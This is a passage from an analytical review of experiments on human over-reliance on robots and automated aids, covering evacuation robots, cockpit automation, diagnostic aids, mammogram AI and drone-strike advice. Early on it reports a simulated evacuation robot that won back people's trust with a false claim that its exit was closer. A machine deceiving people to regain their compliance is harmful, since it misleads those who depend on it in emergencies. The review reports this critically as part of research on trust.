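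An evacuation robot that has made a mistake has no time to regain trust by performing well. In *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (2015), Robinette, Howard and Wagner tested whether a few words could restore trust instead. They used the virtual office described earlier and analysed data from 319 online participants, each paid $2. After a fire alarm, participants had 30 seconds to get a simulated character out. The robot pointed to an unmarked exit, and a marked one was about as close. The robot was followed by 71% of participants when it had earlier led them straight to the meeting room, compared with 24% when it had taken them on a detour through another room.

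After the detour, the robot showed some participants a message. Neither an apology nor a promise to be a better guide "next time" had a clear effect when given on arrival at the meeting room. When the robot apologised or promised to do better "this time" during the emergency, people followed it about as often as if it had never gone wrong. Telling them "This exit is closer" during the emergency also worked. The researchers suggest that a promise about "next time" is weak because there may never be one.

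The importance of timing is less certain than the paper's title suggests. The late promise worked significantly better than the early one, but the difference between the late and early apologies could be due to chance. The researchers also excluded people who could not later identify the robot's message. The two groups that never saw a speech bubble had 56 and 58 people, while the test statistics imply that the others had between 25 and 41. If all the groups started at about the same size, the exclusions left unusually attentive people in the groups that saw messages, which could have exaggerated the messages' effect.

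The robot's message also restored participants' willingness to follow it without giving them good evidence that they should. The claim that its exit was closer was false, and participants did not try to check it.

Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, found something similar in a 2020 simulation. A robot led online participants in a figure of eight around office cubicles before reaching a meeting room. When an emergency began, it pointed to one exit while a crowd of animated people ran toward the other. The exits were equally far away, and a countdown was running. The researchers tested four messages from the robot against a baseline from an earlier experiment, in which it gave none.

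| What the robot told people | Share who followed it |
|---|---|
| Nothing (earlier experiment) | 12% |
| An invitation to follow it, with no reason | 22% |
| "because I am a robot" | 25% |
| "because I am an emergency robot" | 32% |
| "because I know the closest exit" | 44% |

The last two messages produced significantly more following than silence. The increases for the other two could be due to chance, so the experiment does not establish that an empty explanation works. A second experiment found that a long explanation persuaded no more people than a short one and added about seven seconds to the evacuation. There was also no condition in which the robot had guided people well, so the crowd may explain the 12% better than the robot's mistake does.

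Pooled results are less encouraging than these two simulations. The University of Michigan School of Information describes a meta-analysis of 22 studies with 3,763 participants, which compared robots that tried to repair trust with robots that did not. Trying to repair trust had only a small effect overall, with apologies and explanations working best. Most of this research measures what people think of the robot. The simulated evacuations are unusual in recording whether people followed it.

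Trust is harder to repair after repeated failures. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) reports Esterwood and Robert's finding that after three violations of trust, no apology, denial, explanation or promise fully restored a robot's trustworthiness. In the online study reported in *Robot Broken Promise?*, a robot that promised to improve and then failed again lost more trust than one that had given a general apology.

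How people view a partner after a failure also depends on the reason it gives. In *Trust violations due to error or choice* (2025), a human or robot partner led people into a hazard and then explained why. If it said it had failed to detect the threat, people's view of it recovered in every respect. If it said it had knowingly taken the risk to save time, people regained their belief in its ability but not in its goodwill or integrity. The pattern was the same for human and robot partners.

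People may respond better to evidence than to words alone. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) reports that a robot's expressions of apology repaired people's feelings about the interaction more than their belief in the robot's competence. For robots that gather information, the paper recommends showing users a photo of what the robot saw so they can check its answer. Such evidence could help people decide whether to rely on the robot again, whereas an apology can win users back regardless of how good the robot is.

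### Why some people leave and others stay

People cannot react to an error they have not noticed. In the virtual office, 36% of the people whom the robot led on a detour and who got no later message said it had guided them well. A machine's earlier success can also stop people from checking for errors. In *The Development of Overtrust*, by Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach, 110 people imagined going on safari for four weeks and leaving their cat with a feeding robot. Each day they chose between an exciting trip out of phone contact and a dull drive to a village to check on the cat. They checked less as the robot kept working. In the fourth week it failed on three days in a row, and anyone who had stopped checking had no chance to save the cat. Their continued use of the robot was complacency before the error became visible, so it is not evidence of how people respond to errors they have seen.

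To stop following a machine, people also need something else to turn to. Of the 149 people in the virtual office who did not follow the robot, 85% went to the nearby exit marked by a sign in front of them. In the forecasting studies, participants always had their own judgment, and they used it more when they felt they were good at the task. In Study 2, participants paid for coming within 20 percentiles were more confident in themselves than those paid under stricter rules, and less likely to choose the model, although they thought no worse of it. People have to notice the alternative, and many volunteers in the staged fire missed the exit sign. They also have to believe in it, but it can be worse than the machine, as people's own forecasts were in the forecasting studies.

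How the choice is set up may also matter. The forecasters had to decide in advance, with time to think about the model's record, and they had to accept all of its forecasts or none. The volunteers in the staged fire had made no such decision beforehand. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a follow-up to the forecasting study, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, so some of the forecasters' aversion probably came from not wanting to give up control.

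Choosing during an emergency is not enough to keep people following a faulty machine, however. People in the virtual office also chose during the emergency, and most of those who had seen the detour and got no message went another way. But the on-screen instructions had just told them they could take any path, which fits the earlier suggestion that the volunteers in the smoke may not have realised they had a choice.

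## Do pilots, operators and radiologists catch an aid that gives wrong advice?

Most people in the evacuation and forecasting experiments had little to check the machine's advice against. A pilot who doubts a cockpit warning can read the engine instruments, and a radiologist who doubts a program's suggestion can look at the X-ray again. Both have also learned what they should see there. Yet in experiments, many pilots and radiologists accept wrong advice even when the information in front of them contradicts it.

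### False warnings in the cockpit

For *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied pilots of "glass-cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens have replaced most of the dials. The pilots flew simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. In one event, it falsely reported an engine fire. Acting on that message was a commission error, because the other engine indications did not support it. When pilots later explained their decisions, they tended to "remember" cues they would have expected to see but that had not been there.

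The pilots may have glanced at the instruments and seen what they expected, or they may have acted on the message alone and filled in the rest of the memory afterwards. Their recollections cannot show which happened.

Mosier and colleagues also tried to make some pilots feel more accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. The researchers made this comparison after the fact, though, and careful pilots may just be more likely to report feeling accountable.

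*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots dealt with icing under time pressure. One aid told them whether the ice was on the wing or the tail, and another also told them what to do about it. Both improved pilots' decisions when the advice was right. When it was wrong, pilots did worse than with no aid, mainly because they followed it even though the aircraft's movements contradicted it. The harm was greater with the aid that told them what to do.

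### What an imperfect aid adds and takes away

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured these gains and losses more exactly in an experiment published in 1999. Skitka gives the details in *Automation*, her final report to NASA. Eighty undergraduates used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map for 100 events that required them to press a button. Half had an aid that announced events and told them which button to press. It missed six events and gave a wrong instruction on six others.

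Skitka's team told these students that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always accurate. The students took part for course credit and had nothing else at stake. They had about ten seconds to react to a gauge, and they could always ignore the aid. They got feedback after two practice runs, but Skitka mentions none during the main trials.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without it |
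|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the 6 that the aid missed | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 | none given |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

In the experiment that Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) treated as a cause for alarm about modern cockpit design, students with the aid did better overall than students without it. On the 12 events where the aid failed, they got about 5.6 right, compared with 11.8 for students without it, but they more than made up for this on the other 88. At these rates, the aid would have to fail on about one event in five, instead of 12 in 100, before students did worse with it overall. This calculation counts every mistake equally, which would be wrong in an aircraft, where shutting down a healthy engine is far more serious than missing a routine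 radio call.

The commission errors are still a fairly clear case of over-reliance. The students knew that the gauges were never wrong and that the aid sometimes was, yet they followed about two thirds of its wrong instructions, and only one student followed none. They did so despite underestimating the aid's accuracy. They estimated afterwards that its instructions had been right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%.

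Skitka's group later tested whether a second crew member, extra training or a prompt to verify the aid's instructions would help. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of the research, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) concluded that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals and that training or instructions cannot prevent it. Seeing the aid fail might teach people something that instructions do not.

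### After operators have seen the aid fail

Manzey and his colleagues at the Berlin Institute of Technology tested this with a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. When a part breaks, an alarm comes on and an automated aid names the fault. The operator can check this diagnosis by clicking on tank levels, flow meters and graphs, each of which stays visible for ten seconds. Two to four readings are usually enough. The operator then orders a repair, which takes a minute. The warning light stays red if the diagnosis was wrong, so an operator who follows bad advice soon finds out.

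Nobody was in danger in these experiments, and participants received a fixed payment. A clock showed how long each fault had lasted, and participants had two smaller tasks to do at the same time. They had trained for hours to find the faults themselves, so they had a good alternative to the aid. The researchers warned everyone that the aid could be wrong.

In an early experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), 24 people trained with a diagnostic aid. Some saw it give false diagnoses during training, and the others were only told that it might. Those who had seen the failures checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly. According to Manzey and colleagues, 21% of the participants (five people) followed a false diagnosis in the test. The experiment was therefore too small to show much about how seeing failures affects errors.

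*Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) first reported a larger experiment, with 88 participants. The 2012 paper includes the same experiment as its second, so the two papers are not independent evidence for its results. Half of the participants saw the aid give a false diagnosis at the start of the session. After either five or 20 correct diagnoses, the aid gave everyone a false one. The table shows how many people followed this last diagnosis.

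| Correct diagnoses before the final false one | No earlier failure | One earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Both | 9 of 44 (20%) | 2 of 44 (5%) |

Experiencing one failure therefore reduced commission errors and increased checking. In the longer sessions, people who had seen the early failure looked at 97% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis, compared with 92% for people who had not. The evidence on errors is weaker than the percentages make it look, because it comes from 11 people. If the early failure made no difference, a gap in errors this large would still appear about one time in 20.

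Almost all of that gap also comes from the short sessions. After 20 correct diagnoses, three people who had not seen an earlier failure followed the false one, as did two who had. These numbers are too small to show whether the protection lasts. The researchers think it does, because people who had seen the early failure kept checking thoroughly for the whole two hours. Their reported trust, by contrast, fell sharply after the failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to return to its starting level.

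These operators responded to an error more sensibly than the forecasters or the people in the staged fire. They kept using a good aid and checked it more carefully. Unlike the forecasters, they could decide about each piece of advice separately, and unlike the people in the fire, they could easily test it.

What people learn from seeing an aid fail applies only to that kind of failure. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained some participants with an aid that missed two of ten faults, and an experimenter told them how well they had detected the faults. The rest trained with an aid that caught every fault. In the test that followed, the aid missed two faults and then misdiagnosed a third. The analysis covers 23 people.

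When the aid first missed a fault, 80% of the people who had only been warned failed to notice the fault in time, compared with 18% of those who had experienced misses in training. At the second miss, the figures were 22% and 18%. The warned group seems to have learned from a single miss during the test what the others had learned in training.

The false diagnosis then misled 74% of participants, about the same share in each group. People who had experienced misses looked at the system more often while the aid was silent, but they checked its diagnoses no more than anyone else did. In the researchers' earlier work, seeing false diagnoses made people check diagnoses more carefully but not watch the system more closely when no alarm was on.

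An older study by Muir and Moray found that distrust spreads from one function of a machine to another, so people may not always judge the functions separately. Doing so can be reasonable, since a machine may detect faults well even if it explains them badly. It can also leave people exposed to failures they have not yet met. The volunteers in the staged fire may have judged the robot's two jobs separately in a similar way.

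### Checking the right data and still following wrong advice

In the first experiment of the 2012 paper, 42 engineering students in Berlin worked as operators with one of three versions of the aid, which gave 18 correct diagnoses and then a false one. Eighteen students followed the false diagnosis, and 11 of them had looked at all the data they needed to reject it. The fault was not especially hard to identify, since 13 of 14 students who worked without an aid got it right.

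When the readings conflicted with the aid's diagnosis, the students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had before, while those who missed it spent the same time as usual. The students who missed it apparently checked the readings as a routine, without comparing them with the diagnosis.

In the experiment with 88 people, the researchers stopped the simulation as soon as each person had accepted or rejected the false diagnosis, and asked what they had seen. Of the 11 who accepted it, six had not looked at all the data they needed to check it. The other five had, but four of them could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of those four said the nitrogen flow was normal, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, when it was much too low. Only one person followed the aid knowing that the data contradicted it, and he could not clearly explain why. Only four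 of the 77 people who caught the error had similar trouble remembering.

Manzey and colleagues compare this to inattentional blindness, in which people fail to notice something although their eyes are on it. The finding resembles the pilots' memories of cues that were not there, and the Berlin records help to interpret those memories. The timing data from the other experiment suggest that people were looking without paying attention. Participants could instead have read the nitrogen flow correctly and then misremembered it to fit the decision, but this is less likely because they were questioned immediately.

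Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in their review that attention is central to both complacency and automation bias. They found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. When an aid is nearly always right, people have good reason to focus on something else. They report that simple practice does not overcome complacency. People who practise with a working aid mostly find that their checks were unnecessary.

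Their claim that training cannot prevent automation bias seems to conflict with the Berlin results, where one early failure reduced commission errors from 20% to 5%. Part of the explanation is that the failure reduced errors but did not eliminate them. The Berlin participants who experienced it also received something more specific than the warning that every participant heard. Manzey and colleagues recommend that operators experience failures during training.

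People also check an aid's advice less thoroughly when checking takes more effort. In the 2012 paper's first experiment, students looked at 98% of the necessary information when a diagnosis was simple to verify and 91% when it was complicated. The drop was largest among students whose aid carried out the whole repair. They usually looked at the readings but skipped the extra steps needed to tell two similar faults apart.

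### Radiologists reading with a simulated aid

A mammogram gives a radiologist less to go on than a gauge does, because the evidence in the image may be ambiguous and there is no second instrument that is always right. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and sorted them into the categories of BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast imaging. Each mammogram came with a suggested category that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product, but the researchers had made up the suggestions.

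The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the supposed system seem credible. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The table shows the share of mammograms that the radiologists categorized correctly.

| Radiologists' experience | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

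The readings had no consequences for patients, and the radiologists were free to reject any suggestion. Sánchez mentions no feedback on whether the suggestions were right, so a radiologist could recognise an error only by disagreeing with it. The experiment therefore shows how people respond to wrong advice from a machine with a good record, not how they respond after discovering that the machine has erred.

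The size of the fall combines the harm from bad advice with the help from good advice, because it compares wrong suggestions with right ones. It would probably be smaller if measured against unaided reading. Sánchez also points out that a system that is wrong in 12 of 40 cases is much worse than those in clinical use.

*Impact of AI recommendation correctness on diagnostic accuracy in clinical decision-making*, by Kücking and colleagues, tested 223 health professionals on simulated diagnoses and included a baseline without advice. Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, report that correct AI advice made an accurate decision ten times as likely, while incorrect advice pushed accuracy significantly below the baseline. The factor of ten presumably refers to odds, since a probability above 10% cannot rise tenfold. Unlike the mammogram figures, this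 comparison supports the claim that wrong advice leaves professionals worse off than no advice.

An aid can also do harm by failing to flag a problem. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, ten breast-screening readers from the British National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without prompts from an AI system. Of the cancers that the system missed, the readers caught a median of 71% when they worked without it and 39% when they worked with it. Their eye movements changed only when the prompts were incorrect. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included an unusually high number of system errors, but the effect was in the same direction as among the students, who missed gauge events when their aid failed to flag them.

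People may respond this way to advice from any source they consider competent. In another experiment in Sánchez's review, physicians received the same incorrect advice labeled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced their diagnostic accuracy by a similar amount in both cases.

### When the errors stay hidden

Screening results from real clinics are more encouraging than the experiments with planted errors. In the Swedish MASAI trial, which Sánchez also reviews, 105,934 women had their mammograms read either by two readers, as is standard, or with AI support. Readers with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds, a sign of missed cases, were no more common with AI support. The radiologists may well have followed some bad advice, but if they did, the system still helped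 them find more cancers than it caused them to miss.

Hundreds of American hospitals installed the Epic Sepsis Model before anyone had evaluated it independently. The model warns staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Sánchez argues that individual clinicians could not have judged the model's accuracy, because they see alerts one patient at a time.

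The Berlin findings apply only partly to medicine, because people can learn to check an aid more carefully only if they find out about its failures. The Berlin operators learned from a red light within about a minute that the diagnosis was wrong, but a radiologist who agrees with a program's finding that a mammogram is clear may not learn of a mistake for a year or more, if ever.

### What expertise protects against

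Experience helps people reject wrong suggestions. In the mammogram study, very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as inexperienced ones when the suggestion was wrong, although the two groups did almost equally well when it was right. Liu and colleagues also report that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with incorrect AI advice more often than others do. Experts are more likely to have formed their own answer, which they can compare with the machine's.

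Experience offers only partial protection, since even the most experienced radiologists put more than half of the mammograms with wrong suggestions in the wrong category. It seems to help little against omission errors, which the more experienced glass-cockpit pilots were more likely to make. The readers in the eye-tracking study were working professionals, and they still missed most of the cancers that the system had missed. A plausible explanation is that knowledge helps people judge only what they examine closely. This is an inference from separate studies, but it fits Parasuraman and Manzey's finding that both novices and experts become complacent.

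Using an aid may also reduce expertise. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres who perform colonoscopies, examinations of the bowel with a camera. In the three months before their centres introduced an AI system that highlights possible growths, the doctors found adenomas, which can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found adenomas in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they performed without the system. The patients may have differed between the two periods, and no other study has yet tested the finding directly.

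The Berlin students showed a milder version of the same problem within a single day. Those whose aid had carried out repairs for them still improved at diagnosing faults, but unlike the other students, they did not get better at controlling the system by hand. Such a loss would matter most after a visible error, because a person who then stops following the machine has only their own skill to rely on.

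## What do time pressure and danger do to people's checking of advice?

The Berlin operators who checked their aid's diagnoses had time to do so, and a mistake could not hurt anyone. In an emergency, people have less time, a mistake can do more harm, and they may be frightened. Studies often treat these conditions as one, but they can occur separately. A radiologist deciding whether a patient has cancer faces high stakes, but may be calm and have enough time. Someone playing a computer game against the clock has little time but nothing to lose. Someone who smells a neighbour's burnt toast may feel in danger when there is none.

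These conditions should affect checking in different ways. Checking a piece of advice is worthwhile when

(chance that the advice is wrong) × (chance that checking reveals this) × (cost of following wrong advice) > (cost of checking)

Suppose a program gives an ambulance dispatcher a route. One route in ten is bad and adds 20 minutes to the drive, and she would spot half of the bad ones by looking at a traffic map. Looking saves an average of 0.1 × 0.5 × 20 = 1 minute of driving, so she should look if it takes 30 seconds but not if it takes two minutes.

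When time is short, checking takes time needed for other things, so people should check less. When the stakes are higher, wrong advice does more harm, so people should check more, unless the delay is just as dangerous. Fear changes neither the time checking takes nor the harm wrong advice does, but a frightened person may take in less when they check, or may never think of checking. Seeing the machine err should raise the first number in the formula and lead to more checking, as it did in Berlin.

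### Little time

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues asked people online to prescribe medicines to imaginary aliens. Each alien had a list of symptoms and its own rules linking symptoms to medicines, so a participant who took the time could always work out the best answer. An AI system recommended a medicine and gave a reason. It recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%.

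Participants got feedback during practice but not afterwards, so they could recognise an error only by working through the rules. They could always reject the advice. They earned $7, and the best performer in each group got $3 more. Those under time pressure saw one timer for the whole session and another that allowed 60 seconds per alien. If the second timer ran out, it turned red and counted below zero, but participants could still answer.

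In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers. On aliens for which the AI's answer was wrong or second-best, people who saw the advice together with the question gave the same answer as the AI 51% of the time without timers and 56% with them. That difference could be due to chance. People also kept answering quickly after the timers disappeared, which made the timers' effect harder to measure.

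The researchers therefore ran a second experiment in which 316 people each worked either with timers throughout or without any. A second-best medicine earned half credit for accuracy, and the AI alone scored 70% on that scale.

| When the advice appeared | Accuracy, no timers | Accuracy, timers | Gave the AI's answer when it was not the best, no timers | The same, with timers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
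| Never | 66% | 51% | – | – |
| With the question | 77% | 74% | 41% | 59% |
| After a first answer | 79% | 76% | 36% | 44% |

The rise from 41% to 59% is good evidence that time pressure made people accept more bad advice when they saw it at the start. The smaller rise among people who answered first could be due to chance. In another group, which got a random mix of the three arrangements, acceptance of bad advice fell from 50% without timers to 44% with them.

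It is less clear that the hurried participants were over-relying on the AI. People working alone were nearly as accurate as the AI without timers, but with timers their accuracy fell to 51% while the AI's stayed at 70%, so hurried participants had a good reason to rely on it more. Participants who saw the advice with the question cut their time per alien from 76 seconds to 41 and lost only three points of accuracy. Some of the extra matches may also be coincidences, since a hurried person is more likely to choose a second-best medicine on their own.

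Other experiments have not found that time pressure simply makes people rely more on automated advice. Manzey and colleagues gave people either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect each X-ray in a simulated luggage-screening task. Some worked alone, while others had either a highly reliable or a less reliable aid. When the aid gave its advice before people inspected the X-ray, people did worse with less time whether or not they had an aid. When it gave its advice afterwards, only the people working alone did worse with less time.

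Time pressure did not improve overall performance in either luggage experiment, and people with an aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone. If time pressure had made people defer to the highly reliable aid, their results should have moved closer to the aid's. These participants seem to have relied too little on the aid, at least when it was highly reliable.

Time pressure can reduce reliance on AI advice. Swaroop and colleagues describe an experiment by Cao and colleagues (2023) in which people always answered before seeing the AI's recommendation. People usually relied on the AI less when they had less time to reconsider their answer. Having less time to study the task before first answering did not consistently make them rely on it more.

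A plausible explanation for the mixed results is anchoring, the tendency to start from the first answer one sees and adjust it. Hurried people stop adjusting sooner, so they stay close to the machine's advice if they see it first, or to their own answer if they have already given one. This fits the alien experiment, Cao's results and the staged fire, where the robot was already pointing when people opened the door. The luggage experiments are harder to interpret because overall performance does not show how often people followed the aid.

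Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate for each image. In each round, they had a timer for half of the images. They could zoom in to check, but experts often disagree about such estimates, so the AI's errors were hard to see. The study was done online and did not affect any patient's treatment.

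The experts relied on the AI more when they were timed. When they weren't, they were especially inclined to accept its estimate if it resembled a mistaken estimate of their own. The researchers expected time pressure to strengthen this tendency, but it seemed to weaken it. Hurried experts may have compared the AI's estimate with their own judgment less carefully, which would make them less likely to catch its errors but also less likely to accept it merely because it agreed with them.

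Asking people to answer before they see the advice may protect them from some of its errors, but it takes time. Under time pressure in the second alien experiment, people who answered first spent 55 seconds per alien, 14 more than those who saw the advice immediately. Answering first may be worth the extra time for people who often accept bad advice. Participants who accepted a lot of it early in the session tended to keep doing so. In an exploratory analysis of the mixed group under time pressure, these participants scored about 55% on hard questions when the advice came first and 70% when it came after their own answer. Those who accepted less bad advice gained little accuracy from answering first.

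### High stakes

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, put people in charge of a simulated armed drone. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight grey aerial photographs for about two thirds of a second each, all marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall the symbol and say how confident they were.

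A robot then gave its opinion, agreeing with the participant in half of the rounds and disagreeing in the other half, whether or not the participant was right. The participant identified the target a second time, the robot commented again, and the participant decided whether to fire a missile.

To make participants take the task seriously, the researchers showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike. They told participants that sparing an enemy would lead to civilian deaths, so never firing was not a safe choice. The robot said it could process images like these but might be wrong, and that the decision was the participant's. The students in the first experiment got course credit and the online participants in the second got $4.50, whatever they decided.

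| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 students | 423 people online |
| First identification correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed it when the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Changed it when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final identification correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Reversed the decision to fire or withdraw when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

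UC Merced's press release, *Study* (2024), rounded these results, reporting that about two thirds of people changed their minds and that accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%. But the percentages in the paper are shares of decisions, not of people, and the fall in accuracy applies only to rounds when the robot disagreed. Hardly anyone changed their answer when it agreed, so accuracy over all 12 rounds must have fallen by roughly half as much.

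The robot clearly influenced people. Their average confidence was about 55%, so the baseline that Jones and colleagues used predicts that they would change their answers about 22% of the time by chance. The actual rates were about three times as high. People were more likely to change answers they had been less confident in.

Participants had a general warning that the robot could be wrong, but they never found out whether it was, so the experiments do not show that people keep following a machine after seeing it fail. Participants also had no way to check the robot's advice. They could look at the photograph for as long as they liked, but the symbol had gone, so they could compare the robot's opinion only with their own memory. The study therefore measures how much people defer to a robot when they are uncertain, not whether they fail to check advice when they can.

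Holbrook and colleagues suggest that participants might have inferred from the frequent disagreements that the robot was faulty. That would have been difficult, because six disagreements in 12 rounds were only weak evidence against the robot. If a robot is right 90% of the time, a person is right 72% of the time, and their errors are independent, they will disagree in about a third of rounds, and in six or more of 12 rounds about one time in six.

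In the second experiment, people rated the robot's ability at the task 3.78 out of 5 and their own 2.85, so deferring to it often made sense given what they believed. But they had little basis for their belief in the robot's ability beyond its own account of what it could do.

These experiments also don't show how high stakes affect people's judgment, because no group did the same task with trivial stakes. The closest thing to a comparison is that participants were less willing to change their minds after identifying civilians than after identifying enemies. They seem to have considered the consequences of a particular mistake and needed more persuasion to fire than to hold back.

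Earlier experiments give little support to the idea that higher stakes make people more compliant. More people abandoned a bad robot in the maze when a simulated life was at stake than when a cash bonus was, although the two versions differed in other ways. Making pilots more accountable had no significant effect on their errors. According to *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), research on algorithm aversion shows that people become more cautious about algorithms when a decision matters more.

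### What knowledge of AI changes

Horowitz and Kahn tested whether people who know more about AI defer to it less in a military task. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to judge whether aeroplanes belonged to their own armed forces or an adversary's. Participants had ten or seven seconds to judge each picture of a partly hidden plane. They then saw a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, which was randomly right or wrong, and could change their answer. They had received feedback in five practice rounds, but the researchers mention none in the ten main ones. This study did not vary the stakes either, and participants had only a survey answer at stake.

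The researchers scored participants on their knowledge of AI, their experience of using it and how much they had heard about it. They estimated from a model that people with the lowest scores changed their answers after AI advice 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with middling scores and 16% for those with the highest. These percentages include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant, so they are lower than switch rates as defined here and can't be compared directly with the drone results.

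Horowitz and Kahn argue that a little knowledge makes people overconfident about AI, while greater knowledge makes them rely on it appropriately. The rates at which people changed their answers do not establish this alone. People with the most background in AI, whom Horowitz and Kahn describe as well balanced, changed their answers even less often than those with the least, whom they describe as somewhat averse to AI. Better evidence comes from participants who did badly during practice. The accuracy of their responses to AI advice rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased. The results for people with the most background are also uncertain because few people had high background scores. Three quarters scored below about 0.31, and the highest score was 0.86.

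Participants changed their answers after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds than in the easier ones. This is weak evidence about time pressure, because the pictures in the harder rounds also hid more of the plane, and those rounds always came after the easier ones.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy with 702 civilians from the earlier sample who were of similar age and had attended university. The comparison used easier rounds, in which people could see enough of the plane to check the advice. When the AI was wrong, cadets switched to its answer an estimated 8.3% of the time and civilians an estimated 18.2%. Cadets also distinguished more than the civilians did between an aid that had "undergone extensive testing" and one still in testing.

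The cadets had higher AI background scores, and the researchers suggest that the cadets' education helped. But when the researchers accounted for several differences together, AI background did not predict who followed wrong advice. Something else about the cadets may explain the gap, such as their military training or motivation. They also took the survey in 2025, three years after the civilians, by which time many more people had used chatbots.

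The researchers also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds. Based on the totals, this figure appears to include rounds in which people already agreed with the AI and had nothing to change, so it probably overstates algorithm aversion.

### Felt danger

Researchers can give people less time or imaginary lives to protect, but they cannot put them in serious danger. Review boards at American universities must approve research on human participants. The American Psychological Association's ethics code allows deception when a study is valuable enough and no honest method would work, but it forbids deceiving people about research that is reasonably expected to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. A review board may therefore accept a staged fire with artificial smoke, but researchers could not ethically convince people that they were about to die.

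In *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues say they developed the virtual-reality system mentioned earlier partly because they needed a review board's approval. Participants walk by sliding their feet. A robot takes them round a university building, invites them to explore it for two minutes and tells them they can leave by any exit. In a second building, the robot makes two obvious navigation errors, and soon afterwards a gunman attacks.

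In the simulated attack, bystanders escape through nearby exits, but the robot first tells the participant to hide and then heads for a distant exit near the gunman. For a comparison group, it announces an emergency and shuts down. Participants see the robot's mistakes, know they can leave it, and have better exits available. The design therefore addresses two problems with the staged fire, in which people may not have realised they had a choice and nobody faced the emergency without a robot. The paper reports that participants take the attack seriously and behave much as people did in earlier physical experiments, but it does not report how many follow the robot.

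Hiding from a gunman can be sensible, so a participant who obeys this robot's first instruction is not clearly over-relying on it. Walking towards the gunman while other people escape through a closer exit would be much stronger evidence of over-reliance.

Virtual reality lets researchers put every participant through the same emergency and record where they look, how hard they grip the controls and how much their pupils widen. But it cannot make participants believe they might die, because they know they are wearing a headset and the researchers tell them beforehand that life-threatening events may occur. Holbrook and colleagues were adding a suit that uses electrical stimulation to make simulated injuries hurt. The pain would give participants a real reason to avoid mistakes, but a much weaker one than the fear of being shot.

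According to the stress account, fear makes people follow a machine because it narrows their attention and leaves them less able to compare options. Swaroop and colleagues cite research linking the stress of time pressure to lower vigilance, reduced working memory and poorer use of the available information. It is reasonable to expect similar effects from fear. But narrower attention does not necessarily favour the machine, since a frightened person might fix on an exit sign or the door they came in by rather than a robot's flashing arms. Kahn and colleagues cite the crew of the warship USS Vincennes, who, under extreme stress, rejected their system's correct identification of an airliner.

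There is little direct evidence for the stress account. Results from the staged fire and the drone experiments suggest that people can follow a robot without strong fear. Holbrook and colleagues say their task was not particularly stressful, yet people deferred to the robot in most disagreements. The virtual attack can show whether people with wider pupils or a tighter grip follow the robot more often, but something else about those people could explain the difference. A better test would keep the robot's errors, the exits and the time limit the same and change only how threatening the emergency feels.

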